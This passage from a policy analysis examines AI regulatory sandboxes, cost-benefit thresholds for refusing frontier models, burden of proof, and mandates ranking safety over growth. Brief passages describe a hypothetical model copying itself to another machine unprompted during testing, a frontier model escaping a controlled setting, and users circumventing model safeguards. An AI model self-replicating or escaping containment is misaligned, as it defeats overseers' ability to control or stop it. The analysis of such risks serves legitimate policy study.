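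Ministers have not settled whether sandboxes can modify safety rules. In November 2025 Baroness Lloyd, a minister, wrote that statutory red lines such as consumer safety could not be modified (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). In March 2026 Earl Russell, a Liberal Democrat peer, asked her to confirm that no sandbox could modify safety obligations. She replied with a weaker commitment to "robust safeguards" for rights and safety (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The July guidance includes promises of strict controls, time limits and the ability to stop a trial, but does not mention red lines. When an MP asked whether the government would publish a response to its call for evidence, the minister who answered promised only further details "shortly" (UK Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

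A complete ban on modifying safety rules would leave the Lab with little to do, because many of the rules that obstruct new technology have a safety purpose. The government could instead require a safety outcome, for example that patients be at least as safe as under the old rule. That would allow useful trials, but the people running a trial would have to judge whether it was safe enough, whereas a red line would apply regardless of their opinion.

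Responsible AI UK, a research programme that answered the call for evidence, suggested keeping safety standards in place wherever irreversible harm is possible. Applied literally, this rule would prevent the X-ray trial, because a missed cancer can kill. The rule is probably too strict for medicine, where delay also kills and doctors can measure both harms. It is more attractive for frontier AI, because the harm could reach far more people than those who agreed to the trial.

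### From a trial to a permanent law

If a trial succeeds, the government wants to write the change into law quickly. DSIT is considering doing this through secondary legislation, which Parliament can normally accept or reject but not amend. A power that lets ministers change an Act of Parliament this way is called a Henry VIII power.

Carr doubts that the stronger growth duty will achieve much, but thinks the Bill may contain "the mother of all Henry VIII powers" and hopes it does. The argument for such powers is that Parliament makes law too slowly to keep up with technology, so ministers need more freedom to adjust it. A trial would also give Parliament better evidence than it has for most new laws. Dowden expects peers to object to ministers' powers to direct regulators under the Bill, and they would probably dislike a power to rewrite the regulators' statutes at least as much.

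The constitutional objection is that Parliament may have put a protection in an Act so that a minister could not remove it alone. A practical objection is that a trial tests selected companies under close supervision, while DSIT wants the permanent change to let all businesses use what the trial has proved. For example, five hospitals with expert staff and regular audits might use an X-ray reader safely during a trial. A sixth could then buy a cheaper system and check it less often, and the trial would not have tested whether that was safe. A permanent law could reduce this danger by keeping the trial's conditions, such as the audits, but companies would then save less money.

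The minister who launched a trial to promote growth would also have a reason to call it a success. DSIT wants companies to avoid "regulatory cliff-edges", where a trial ends and the product becomes illegal again. A cliff-edge is hard on a company whose product works, but if the government removes it in every case, the waiver becomes effectively permanent.

The Institute for the Future of Work (IFOW), a research organisation, uses sandboxes differently. Its *AI Growth Lab Consultation* (2025) describes a project that tests possible future regulation before it is formally adopted. For example, a hospital might test a requirement that its AI system pass every uncertain scan to a radiologist. Such a trial could lead to a stricter law as easily as a looser one.

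### Sandboxes in Europe and the United States

Europe has been slow to set up AI sandboxes. The Omnibus gave member states until 2 August 2027, a year longer than before, to have at least one running, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. Marcelin (2026), in *AI regulatory sandboxes*, describes Spain as the most advanced country, with a sandbox that opened in 2025 with 12 high-risk systems. The Spanish authority used what it learned to publish guidelines for other companies. As of August 2025, 16 countries had not announced any plans for a sandbox.

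Marcelin warns that companies may choose the least demanding sandbox. The amended law gives them more reason to do so, because the Commission's detailed rules must give participation the same legal effects across the EU (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 58*). A weak sandbox in one country could therefore affect people in the other 26 member states. The rules are also supposed to set common principles for admission, supervision and exit, which would limit the problem if authorities apply them consistently.

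The AI Office may now open its own sandbox for AI systems that it supervises and that are not yet on the market. A frontier developer could enter a chatbot, although smaller companies get priority. Taking part does not let a developer avoid the separate duties on frontier models.

In the United States, Senator Ted Cruz introduced the SANDBOX Act in September 2025. A company could apply to the White House's science office for relief from federal rules that hindered its AI product. The agency responsible for each rule would have 90 days to respond, and the office could presume that an agency that missed the deadline did not object. If the agency refused, the company could appeal to the office. An understaffed agency could therefore lose control over its own rule by responding late. The Center for American Progress' *The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse* calls the bill an unprecedented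 mechanism for broad federal deregulation. The bill's supporters can answer that companies would have to disclose the risks and explain how they would reduce them.

Two states already have schemes. Utah's 2024 law lets the state's AI office negotiate agreements with individual companies. These can include reduced fines and time to correct a violation. Texas created a broader programme in a law that took effect in January 2026. It lets participants test AI systems without a licence they would otherwise need, and protects them from prosecution under the rules the state has waived.

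| Scheme | Who decides | Length and renewal | What it cannot waive |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK powers (planned) | Ministers create each sandbox | Limited, but no length set | Red lines, still undefined |
| EU AI Act | National authority or AI Office | Depends on the project; extendable | Liability for damage |
| SANDBOX Act (US bill) | White House science office, after agency review | Two years, renewable up to ten in total | No fixed list |
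| Utah (2024 law) | State AI office | 12 months, with one extension of up to 12 | No fixed list; each agreement sets terms |
| Texas | State technology department and the relevant agency | 36 months, extendable for good cause | The state's bans on certain harmful uses of AI |

The length of a waiver matters for AI because a ten-year waiver would outlast several generations of models, and the system in use at the end might have little in common with the one the agency reviewed. Texas has the clearest list of protections that waivers cannot suspend, including its bans on AI designed to encourage self-harm or to discriminate unlawfully. The planned British scheme and the federal bill have no participants because neither is law.

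### What the evaluations measured

The British government relies heavily on results from finance. DSIT expects companies in the AI Growth Lab to attract 6.6 times as much investment as they would without a sandbox. It also credits the FCA's innovation programme with bringing products to market 40 per cent faster than standard authorisation.

The best-known academic study, *Inside the regulatory sandbox* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020), found a much smaller effect on investment. It compared companies already in the FCA's sandbox with companies admitted in later groups, and with similar companies that never took part. Entering the sandbox raised the amount of capital a company obtained by about 15 per cent, and its chance of raising any capital by about 50 per cent.

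The comparison with later entrants is useful because the FCA considered both groups good enough to admit. Comparing participants with other companies would exaggerate the benefit, since a regulator tends to choose companies that investors would have liked anyway. This selection probably explains much of the gap between 15 per cent and 6.6 times, though the two figures may also cover different companies and forms of support. Even the smaller effect is valuable to a young company. The study suggests that investors saw admission as a sign of quality and worried less about regulation.

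None of these figures measures safety. A sandbox could bring products to market 40 per cent faster because officials answered participants' questions promptly or because they asked participants fewer questions. To tell which, a researcher would need to know how often participants' products harmed customers, compared with similar products that went through the normal process, and how many trials the regulator stopped early. Marcelin also cites a warning in a World Bank report on finance that extra administration and a lack of resources could outweigh a sandbox's benefits.

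The AI Airlock, which the medicines regulator (MHRA) runs for AI medical devices, deals more directly with safety. One of its current subjects is software that listens to a consultation and writes the clinical notes. The regulator wants to know when such a tool stops being a dictation aid and starts to influence treatment, and how its developer can update it often without endangering patients. Any regulator of changing AI products will have to answer these questions. The UK Government has given the Airlock funding for several years and describes the result as a clearer route to market "without compromising safety", but its progress report gives no safety figures to support this.

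### A provisional yes

A regulator that is unsure about a product normally has to either approve or refuse it. A sandbox lets the regulator approve it provisionally. This helps with reformers' main complaint, that regulators who fear blame will refuse anything new. If the regulator can limit a product to 200 users and withdraw it next month, a mistake does less harm, so the regulator can reasonably accept weaker evidence at the start. The trial also produces evidence that the regulator would not get by refusing the product.

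How much evidence depends on how common the harm is. If a product causes harm with probability p each time someone uses it, and the uses are independent, the chance of seeing no harm in n uses is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives the highest rate of harm that a clean trial of that size leaves plausible:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

In January 2026, for example, Utah allowed a company called Doctronic to renew certain prescriptions with an AI system instead of a doctor. Under the terms announced then, doctors would review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the system worked alone. This review is far better than no test, but if doctors found no errors in a class, the true error rate could still be as high as 3 ÷ 250, or 1.2 per cent. That rate may be acceptable for a routine drug if later checks catch the mistakes, but it would be much too high for an error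 likely to kill.

A trial can also make a later refusal more harmful. Suppose a hospital gets a waiver for the X-ray reader and, because the system works well, lets four of its ten radiologists leave without replacing them. Two years later, auditors find that the system misses two more cancers in every 10,000 scans than a radiologist would. Withdrawing the system now would create a long queue, and the delays might harm more patients than the errors. The regulator could then be right to leave the system running, even though it would have refused the waiver if it had known the error rate at the start.

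Governments judge sandboxes mainly by how much investment they attract. But more investment means more people could lose money if the regulator ends the trial, and a growth duty would require the regulator to consider those losses. Sandboxes that attract more investment are therefore harder to close.

Good design can limit the problem. The hospital could keep enough radiologists to take over, and the regulator could cap the number of patients until the first results arrive. The two sides could agree in advance which error rate would end the trial, so that nobody has to set the standard after the money has been spent. The waiver could also expire automatically, which would put the burden of proof on the company that wants an extension. These precautions cost money, and some companies would decide that a trial was no longer worth it.

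### Would a sandbox suit frontier models?

The effect of a sandbox depends on what the law requires without one. Where a company needs advance approval, as it does for a medicine, a sandbox lets it start sooner. But neither Britain nor the United States normally requires approval for a frontier model, so a compulsory trial period would make the rules stricter. OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6, which began with a small group of partners, was somewhat like such a trial period.

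The AI Growth Lab could affect the risks from frontier models, although ministers do not intend it for the most dangerous ones. Baroness Lloyd told the Lords that the Lab was separate from the question of superintelligent AI and pointed to AISI's testing instead, according to the record on Westminster Brief. The two are harder to separate in practice, because global AI developers could apply and many of the products would run on frontier models. A waiver might let such a model act without human approval in a law firm or a hospital, which would increase the damage if its behaviour changed after an update.

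A limited trial to decide whether to release a frontier model would work best for problems that appear often in normal use. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can watch for bad medical advice or unreliable code, correct it and cut off access if necessary. A few weeks with a million users would reveal more about these faults than most laboratory tests.

A trial can miss rare dangers. If a model does something seriously harmful once in every 100,000 uses, a trial of 10,000 uses has about a 90 per cent chance of missing it. At ten million uses a day, the same model would cause about 100 such incidents daily. To be reasonably confident that the rate was below one in a million, the developer would need three million uses without an incident, and testers would have to recognise any incident that occurred.

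Even a very large trial could give false reassurance about deliberate misuse. The trusted partners who take part are companies with reputations to protect, so their good behaviour reveals little about what a criminal would do with the same model. Specialists who try to break the safeguards, as AISI's do, provide better evidence of this risk, and they can work before anyone outside has access.

A trial is also safe only if the regulator can end it. The attack on Hugging Face showed that even a controlled setting may not contain a frontier model. A developer could limit a trial of an open-weight model to 50 laboratories, but if one copy leaked, the regulator could no longer end the model's use. The regulator could instead allow trials on the developer's servers and refuse publication of the weights. It would still have to make a final decision on publication, based on whatever evidence the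 trials had produced.

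## How does counting economic costs change the evidence needed to refuse a model?

The more weight a regulator gives to the benefits lost by refusing a model, the stronger the evidence of danger it needs before it refuses. A short calculation gives the size of this effect and suggests that the burden of proof can matter more than the weight.

### The threshold

Let p be the chance that a model causes severe harm, H the value of the harm that refusal would avert, and B the benefit that refusal would forgo. On average, refusal averts a loss of p × H, so it is worth its cost when:

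pH > B

A growth duty may lead the regulator to give the lost benefit extra weight, w. Safety law may pull the other way, by requiring precautions that cost up to g times as much as the harm they avert. Including both gives:

g × pH > w × B, so refuse when p > wB ÷ (gH)

Suppose, using invented figures, that a model would bring benefits of £2 billion and could cause a disaster costing £200 billion. A regulator that weighs harm and benefit equally should refuse the model if the chance of disaster is above 2 ÷ 200, or 1 per cent. Doubling the weight on lost benefits (w = 2) raises the threshold to 2 per cent. If safety law also favours caution by a factor of ten (g = 10), the threshold falls to 0.2 per cent.

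No growth duty specifies w, which therefore describes how officials behave and might differ between two people in the same office.

There is a good argument that w should never exceed 1. B already includes the growth that the model would bring, so doubling B counts that growth twice. Supporters of growth duties can reply that regulators start with w below 1, because nobody blames them for benefits that never appear. If a regulator has been counting only half of the lost benefit, its threshold in the example is 0.5 per cent, and a growth duty that raises w to 1 corrects a mistake. But the same duty could lead a regulator that already counted benefits correctly to overcount them.

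### How strong must the evidence be?

The regulator will have some estimate of a model's risk before testing it, perhaps from the behaviour of earlier models. Test results raise or lower that estimate. The strength of a result is its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the result is if the model is dangerous than if it is safe. Multiplying the odds that the model is dangerous before the test by this ratio gives the odds afterwards.

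Suppose the starting estimate of the risk is 0.2 per cent, or odds of 1 to 499. The unweighted threshold is a risk of 1 per cent, or odds of 1 to 99, so the regulator needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 5 (499 ÷ 99) to reach it. Reaching a risk of 2 per cent, or odds of 1 to 49, requires a ratio of about 10. The cautious rule's threshold is 0.2 per cent, so the model is already there before testing begins.

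A test that catches half of all dangerous models and wrongly flags one safe model in ten has a likelihood ratio of 5. If a model fails this test, the regulator has just enough evidence to refuse it when w is 1. When w is 2, failing a test that catches the same share of dangerous models is enough only if the test wrongly flags no more than one safe model in 20.

Under the cautious rule, the developer can release the model only if it passes the test, which lowers the estimated risk to about 0.11 per cent. The other two rules allow release unless the regulator has a failed test to justify refusing the model.

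The starting estimate matters at least as much as the weight. A regulator that began at 0.02 per cent would need likelihood ratios of about 50 and 100 to reach the thresholds of 1 and 2 per cent. Each generation of frontier models differs from the last, so two competent experts could easily choose starting estimates that differ by a factor of ten.

### Who has to prove the risk?

The calculation so far assumes the regulator has a single figure for p, but real tests are more likely to produce a range. Suppose they put the risk between 0.1 and 5 per cent, and the threshold is either 1 or 2 per cent. A developer that must show the risk is below the threshold fails because the true figure could be 5 per cent, and a regulator that must show it is above the threshold also fails because the true figure could be 0.1 per cent.

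| Rule | Threshold | Likelihood ratio needed from a 0.2% start | Developer must prove safety | Regulator must prove danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 1% | About 5 | Refuse | Release |
| Growth weight of 2 | 2% | About 10 | Refuse | Release |
| Growth weight of 2, safety factor of 10 | 0.2% | None | Refuse | Release |

Only very large weights would change these results. With no safety factor, a developer that had to prove safety would succeed only if w were above 5. A regulator that had to prove danger would succeed only if g were above 10, or above 20 if a growth duty had doubled w.

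The growth weight matters more if the regulator is allowed to act on its best estimate. If its experts estimate the risk at 1.5 per cent, it refuses the model under equal weights and releases it when w is 2. The weight would also determine the outcome if better tests narrowed the range to between 1.2 and 1.8 per cent, whoever had to prove the case. For now, evidence about frontier models is rarely that precise.

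The burden of proof also affects who pays for better evidence. A developer that must prove safety has a reason to fund tests that reduce the uncertainty. If the regulator must prove danger, the developer benefits from ambiguous results and has less reason to help resolve them. But requiring the developer to prove safety can also be unfair, because it amounts to a ban if no practical test can rule out a rare danger.

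### Gross disproportion in British law

British health and safety law favours caution through both the safety factor and the burden of proof. The ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") rule rests on the Court of Appeal's explanation of "reasonably practicable" in *Edwards v National Coal Board* in 1949. The owner must show that the money, time and trouble of averting a risk are in "gross disproportion" to the risk before leaving out a precaution.

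HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, a guide for inspectors, describes the result as a presumption that the company will take the precaution. The law can therefore require a measure whose costs exceed its benefits. Spending £1 million to save five people from bruised knees is clearly grossly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people clearly is not.

In between, HSE has no formula for g, and the courts have not said which considerations count in setting it. According to HSE's guidance on cost-benefit analysis, its nuclear inspectors started from figures that HSE gave to the 1987 inquiry into the Sizewell B power station. These allowed costs of up to three times the benefits for risks to workers. For risks to the public, the limit was twice the benefits where the risk was low and ten times where it was high.

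The factor of ten in the worked example is therefore at the top of the range, and a regulator would have to judge the risk high before using it. A growth weight of two would cancel a safety factor of two and return the threshold to 1 per cent. The regulator would have a fair case for ten, because HSE allows greater disproportion for more severe possible accidents as well as for more likely ones.

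Using ALARP to refuse a model would extend the test beyond its normal use, which is to determine which precautions a company must take while an activity continues. HSE judges separately whether a risk is tolerable at all. The Court of Appeal was also describing the owner's sacrifice, whereas most of the benefit lost by refusing a frontier model would be its users'. A growth duty gives the regulator a reason to include their losses, which could make B much larger than the developer's lost profit. Ministers have also promised to define gross disproportion in law as part of their nuclear reforms, so its meaning may change.

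Inspectors usually compare the company's precautions with established good practice, without calculating anything. There is little established practice for frontier models, so a regulator would have to work from what HSE calls first principles, which still include a presumption that the company should take any further precaution that would reduce the risk. HSE does not enforce a high standard just because a few companies have adopted it, so one developer's unusually strict safeguards would not automatically bind the others.

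The closest British precedent for a compulsory AI safety case comes from the major accident hazard rules (COMAH) for sites that store large amounts of dangerous chemicals. According to HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, operators of the most dangerous sites must demonstrate in a safety report that they have made risks as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).

### What American courts have required

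In the United States, whether an agency may consider costs, and how much it must prove, depends on the wording of each statute. The cases below concern general rules rather than decisions on single products, so they would apply to a decision on a frontier model only by analogy.

In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the limit on benzene in workplace air from ten parts per million to one. Benzene causes leukaemia at high exposures, but OSHA had little evidence about exposures below ten. It presumed that no level of a carcinogen was safe unless there was clear proof otherwise, and set the limit as low as industry could manage. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this approach in *Industrial Union Dept., AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980). OSHA first had to find that existing exposures posed a significant risk. Under the lead opinion, OSHA had to show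 that such a risk was "at least more likely than not", though only three of the nine justices supported that passage.

The opinion still allowed OSHA to act without scientific certainty and to make cautious assumptions if reputable science supported them. A one-in-a-billion chance of death was plainly insignificant, but a reasonable person might act on a chance of one in a thousand. Congress could also put the burden of proof on companies, as it had for some toxic substances.

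A more-likely-than-not rule can produce a different result from a calculation of expected harm. Suppose testers believe there is an 80 per cent chance that a model's risk is 0.1 per cent and a 20 per cent chance that it is 5 per cent. The average risk is 1.08 per cent, just enough to refuse the model under equal weights. But the regulator cannot show that the risk is more likely than not above 1 per cent, because testers put the chance of that at only 20 per cent. To refuse the model, it would have to persuade a court that even a 0.1 per cent risk was significant, which might be true if the potential disaster were large enough.

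OSHA had to prove a significant risk, but it did not have to show that its rule was worth the money. A year later the Supreme Court upheld OSHA's limits on cotton dust, although the agency had not compared their costs with their benefits.

A ban proved much harder to defend. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) spent ten years preparing one on almost all asbestos products. It expected the ban to save 148 or 202 lives, depending on how they were counted, at a cost of about $450 million to $800 million. In *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, sent the ban back to the agency. At the time, the Toxic Substances Control Act required the EPA to use the "least burdensome" adequate measure, so the court wanted it to assess lighter options, such as warning labels, before it banned anything. The EPA had calculated the ban's effects only in comparison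 with taking no further action.

The Fifth Circuit also objected to how the EPA dealt with benefits it had not counted. The agency had counted only the lives it would save by 2000. By that count, the ban on asbestos pipe would save about three lives, at $43 million to $76 million each. The EPA argued that later, uncounted lives justified the price, but the court refused to let unquantified benefits serve as a "trump card". It wanted a stronger case for banning products that had no substitute, and where substitutes existed, it wanted the EPA to consider whether they were dangerous too. A regulator of frontier models would struggle to meet most of these demands, because the worst risks are the hardest to quantify and a model's newest abilities may have no substitute.

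According to Rothschild (2024), the EPA stopped using the Act to seek bans on chemicals after this defeat, and people long regarded the law as ineffective. Congress rewrote it in 2016. The current text, in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade § 2605*, separates two decisions. The EPA first decides whether a chemical presents an unreasonable risk "without consideration of costs or other nonrisk factors". If it does, the EPA must restrict the chemical enough to remove that unreasonable risk. The EPA considers costs, innovation and possible substitutes when choosing restrictions, but it no longer has to choose the least burdensome one.

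The 2016 law also requires the EPA to treat a chemical as high priority and study it further when the agency lacks the information to classify it as low priority. For new chemicals, the U.S. Code requires the EPA to judge the risk before they reach the market, again without considering costs.

Companies are contesting how certain the EPA must be about a chemical's safety. Engler (2026), in *Written Testimony of Richard E. Engler, Ph.D*, told senators on behalf of an industry coalition that the law does not clearly distinguish a chemical that is "not likely" to present an unreasonable risk from one that "may" present it. In its summary of a draft bill, the Senate committee complained that the review process was hindering American competitiveness, according to Bergeson & Campbell's *Senate Committee Examines Draft TSCA Legislation, Focusing on New Chemical Review* (2026). The Environmental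 Law Institute's *TSCA Legislative Action in 2026* (2026) reports that both chambers have drafted substantive changes. Congress could help the industry by letting the EPA approve chemicals on weaker evidence of safety, without giving growth any extra weight.

Two rulings on air pollution show that a statute's wording can decide whether a regulator may consider costs. The Clean Air Act tells the EPA to set air quality standards that protect public health with "an adequate margin of safety". In *Whitman v. American Trucking Assns., Inc.* (2001), the U.S. Supreme Court held that this wording barred the agency from considering costs. The Court accepted that closing whole industries could harm people's health, but found that Congress had addressed this elsewhere in the Act.

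A body that cannot consider costs needs a separate limit on risk, as nuclear regulators have for radiation doses. Barring costs is not the same as setting w to zero in the formula, which would make the threshold zero and require the regulator to refuse every model that carried any risk.

The other ruling, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), concerned a statute that let the EPA regulate hazardous pollutants from power plants if this was "appropriate and necessary". The agency decided that it was, without considering cost. The justices held by five votes to four that "appropriate" required the agency to consider cost, though not to put a monetary value on every effect. The dissenters argued that the EPA had considered costs repeatedly at later stages. A statute that allowed a body to refuse a model where "appropriate" would probably also require it to consider costs. Those costs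 would include harm to health, so the regulator would have to consider the medical uses it was blocking.

According to *Regulating Risks after ATA* (Sunstein, 2001), agencies may generally consider costs unless Congress has expressly decided otherwise. In 2024 the Supreme Court stopped deferring to agencies' interpretations of ambiguous statutes. If Congress creates an AI regulator and leaves the role of costs unclear, judges will have more say than the regulator in deciding that role.

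### When a lighter measure might be enough

The worked example compares refusal with doing nothing. Suppose instead that the regulator could require safeguards that remove 90 per cent of the possible harm and reduce the model's benefits by £0.2 billion. Compared with requiring safeguards, refusal would avert only the remaining £20 billion of harm and give up the remaining £1.8 billion of benefits. The threshold for refusal becomes 1.8 ÷ 20, or 9 per cent, while a risk of about 0.11 per cent would justify the safeguards. Making safeguards available raises the threshold for refusal far more than doubling w did.

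The asbestos ruling required a comparison of this kind, and the European Union reaches a similar result through proportionality. Under this principle, a measure must be suitable for its aim, go no further than necessary and impose burdens that are not excessive for what it achieves. Courts do not quantify these judgments, so EU law has no fixed w or g. But before withdrawing a model, the Commission would need to explain why safeguards were not enough, even if Article 93 of the AI Act requires no particular evidence.

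The threshold then depends on how well the safeguards work. If they remove only 10 per cent of the harm, refusal averts the remaining £180 billion at the same cost of £1.8 billion, and the threshold returns to 1 per cent. Users may find ways around a safeguard, as they did with Fable 5, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can try to remove its safeguards. A mandate that required the oversight body to assume safeguards work until someone proves otherwise would therefore make refusal much harder, even if it never mentioned growth.

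### The case for counting costs

A regulator that refuses one model over a 0.5 per cent risk and allows another with a 3 per cent risk, when the stakes are the same, is protecting people badly. A written calculation makes such inconsistencies easier to find and makes officials record the benefits they are giving up. HSE recommends a sensitivity analysis, which means changing the assumptions to see whether the answer changes. Critics can do the same with a published calculation, but they have little to check if the regulator says only that it has balanced the relevant factors.

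Counting costs doesn't necessarily favour developers. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, estimated that avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth about $100,000 to each person, more than the economy produces per person in a year. If AI posed such a risk over the next two decades, spending 5 per cent of national income a year to reduce it could be justified, depending on how well the spending worked. In most versions of his model, spending at least 1 per cent was justified even with no weight given to future generations. He told the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) that a 1 per cent probability of disaster is enough for people to want action.

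These estimates value a life at about $10 million. A disaster that killed 20,000 people would cost about $200 billion, and one that killed a million would cost $10 trillion. If a model that brought benefits of $2 billion could cause the larger disaster, a probability above 0.02 per cent would be enough to justify refusing it. But Jones was studying how much to spend on reducing risk, not whether to ban particular models. His argument would support research or better safeguards first if they could reduce the risk more cheaply.

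Shulman and Thornley similarly argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that standard cost-benefit analysis already supports much more spending on preventing catastrophes. They prefer it to arguments about the distant future, which democratic governments cannot use because they could justify extreme sacrifices by people alive now.

Others reach the opposite conclusion by the same method. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), an article on states' legal obligation to regulate AI, quotes McGinnis, who sees "an overwhelming case against" current regulation of AI for existential risks because it would slow progress that brings extraordinary benefits. Critics of regulation also argue that governments should discount the threat because it is neither imminent nor likely. The two sides disagree mainly about the size of p and B, and if the calculation were published, each would at least have to say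 which figures it rejects.

B may be smaller than a developer would claim. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a paper on British AI regulation, predicts that most economic gains will come from applying AI rather than developing it. Businesses that lose one model can often use another. In that case, refusal costs them only the difference in value between the two models until a safer version arrives. If rival models provide 90 per cent of the £2 billion benefit, B is £0.2 billion and the threshold falls to 0.1 per cent.

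H can shrink in the same way. Refusing one model averts little harm if rival models are equally dangerous. The paper also warns that overly strict British rules could deny people the technology without much reducing global risks. A criminal abroad could still use a model banned only in Britain. If a British refusal averted a fifth of the £200 billion harm, the threshold would rise to 5 per cent. A medium-sized country may therefore find it harder to refuse a frontier model released worldwide than the United States or the EU would, even if officials in all three agree about the danger.

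### Objections for frontier AI

The most serious objection is that H may depend almost entirely on a guess about the worst outcome. Suppose a disaster would probably cost £100 billion, but experts think there is a 1 per cent chance it would cost £10 trillion. The average is about £200 billion, and half of it comes from the unlikely case. If the experts lower that chance to 0.1 per cent, the average falls to about £110 billion and the threshold for refusal rises from 1 to 1.8 per cent. This small change in a figure nobody can measure has almost the same effect as doubling the weight on growth.

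A defender of the calculation can answer that a regulator who refuses to write down a guess still relies on one. The regulator can also calculate the threshold first and then ask whether a risk above it is plausible. This helps if the threshold is far above or below most experts' estimates, but not if their estimates are spread around it.

Another response is to use costs only to find the cheapest way to reach a goal already set. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* calls this cost-effectiveness and distinguishes it from cost-benefit analysis. According to the article, Sunstein recommends only cost-effectiveness where there is a risk of catastrophe. The government would decide how much risk it accepts, and the regulator would compare the costs of different ways to stay within that limit. The 2016 chemicals law works roughly this way. The disadvantage is that a government that ignored costs entirely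 when choosing the limit might set one that blocked very valuable models.

A simple choice between release and refusal leaves out the value of waiting, which matters when harm could be irreversible. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) expects tremendous benefits from frontier AI but warns of severe and potentially irreversible harms. Suppose the regulator could delay the illustrative model for six months at a cost of £0.2 billion, and that tests during that time would catch 80 per cent of dangerous models and raise no false alarms. Waiting would then be worthwhile if the risk were above about 0.13 per cent. At the starting estimate of 0.2 per cent, the regulator should wait, but under equal weights it should not refuse the model permanently.

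Delay can also cause deaths, as it does when X-rays go unread, and B should include them. The regulator should be less willing to wait if the extra months are unlikely to produce better evidence, or if it has already delayed the same model several times.

A calculation can also understate H, because a developer's losses are easier to count than the harm from a rare disaster. In *Michigan v. EPA*, the agency could quantify only $4 million to $6 million a year in direct benefits from a rule that cost $9.6 billion a year. Including side benefits, such as less soot, raised the total to between $37 billion and $90 billion, so whether the rule appeared to be worth its cost depended on which benefits the analyst included.

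Benefits also usually arrive sooner than harms, and analysts discount later effects. HSE gives the Treasury's standard discount rate as 3.5 per cent a year. At that rate, £200 billion of harm in 20 years counts as about £100 billion today, which doubles the threshold to about 2 per cent if the benefits are immediate. HSE's lower effective rate for health and safety, 1.5 per cent, would raise it only to about 1.3 per cent. A regulator could therefore give extra weight to growth by choosing the standard rate.

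Reformers can reply that some benefits are also hard to count, such as a medical discovery that nobody has made yet. Including them would raise B, so a developer has a strong incentive to argue for it. The public has no comparable advocate with detailed knowledge of the model's risks, so the regulator would need its own experts to estimate H as thoroughly.

The procedure for reviewing cost-benefit analyses can add a bias that the method does not have. In the United States, a White House office reviews these analyses when agencies propose major rules. Livermore (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk Review*, points out that this process can stop an unwise action but rarely examines a decision to do nothing, even though inaction is more likely to make a catastrophe worse. He wants the office to look for neglected catastrophic risks, including those from advanced AI, and affordable ways to reduce them.

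The same imbalance could affect decisions on individual models. If a body must calculate the lost benefits when it refuses a model but need not estimate the expected harm when it allows one, refusing will take more work and invite more criticism. Requiring both estimates for every decision would remove much of this bias, though the body would need enough specialists to estimate the harm credibly.

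## How can a mandate be written so that safety outranks growth?

Even a body that estimates the harm and benefit of every decision needs a rule for when safety and growth conflict. Legislators have four main ways to write one. They can give safety strict priority, set a minimum safety standard and consider growth only once it is met, make growth a secondary objective, or assign safety and growth promotion to separate bodies.

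An invented case helps to compare them. A developer wants to release a model that halves the time biologists need to find a promising drug. Independent testers gave the model 400 tasks in a simulated computer network, and in two of them it copied itself to another machine without being told to. The developer blames badly worded tasks. The testers are unsure, and a larger study would take three months. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 0.06 to 1.8 per cent, so the fault could be very rare or fairly common.

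### Strict priority

British aviation law has one of the clearest rankings of safety above other aims. Under the *Transport Act 2000*, the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) must exercise its functions over air traffic services "so as to maintain a high standard of safety". This duty has priority over the CAA's duties to airlines, airports and passengers, and over efficiency, licence holders' finances, international obligations and environmental guidance. If these lesser duties conflict with each other, the CAA can balance them as it thinks reasonable.

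The same wording applies to airspace decisions, where the *Transport Act 2000* ranks safety above seven other considerations. These include national security, which governments usually treat as a reason to override other goals. The UK government's *air navigation guidance 2026* keeps this ranking, describing the need for a high standard of safety as "overriding".

Because the duty is mandatory, a court could overturn a decision in which the CAA had put an airline's costs ahead of safety. But Parliament gave priority to a high standard of safety, not to every possible improvement, which would have kept aircraft on the ground. Judges would probably let the CAA decide what counts as a high standard, and growth can influence that decision. A regulator under pressure could therefore accept a lower standard while still ranking safety above growth.

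The Act also requires the CAA to impose the minimum restrictions on licence holders, and does not list this duty among those ranked below safety. The duty would compete with safety if it were unqualified, but it does little harm because the restrictions must be consistent with the CAA's functions, which include maintaining safety.

A ranking also needs to bind whoever makes the decision. According to the CAA's *Legislative framework to airspace change*, the Secretary of State can "call in" some proposals and decide them in place of the CAA. An AI law that gave ministers a similar power would have to put them under the same duty.

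In the invented case, strict priority for safety makes refusal easier to defend, because faster drug research cannot make up for an inadequate standard of safety. But the oversight body would still have to decide whether the unexplained copying made the standard inadequate. The Transport Act wording does not assign a burden of proof, so the body could justify whichever decision it preferred by calling either the evidence of danger or the evidence of safety too weak.

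The opposite failure is a body that considers only safety. *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* warns that ranking an agency's goals can lead it to neglect the lower ones. Lee (2019), a law professor, similarly argues that an agency that puts one core mission first will give attention to only some problems. Here the lower goal includes getting new drugs to patients who need them, so neglecting it could lead to deaths.

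### A safety floor

A floor is a minimum level of safety that the regulator must require, whatever the benefits of allowing less. Legal limits on radiation doses work this way, as does the US law that requires the EPA to remove a chemical's unreasonable risk before considering costs. Above the floor, the regulator can weigh further precautions against their cost. Developers know in advance what level of safety they must achieve, and officials know when to disregard arguments about growth.

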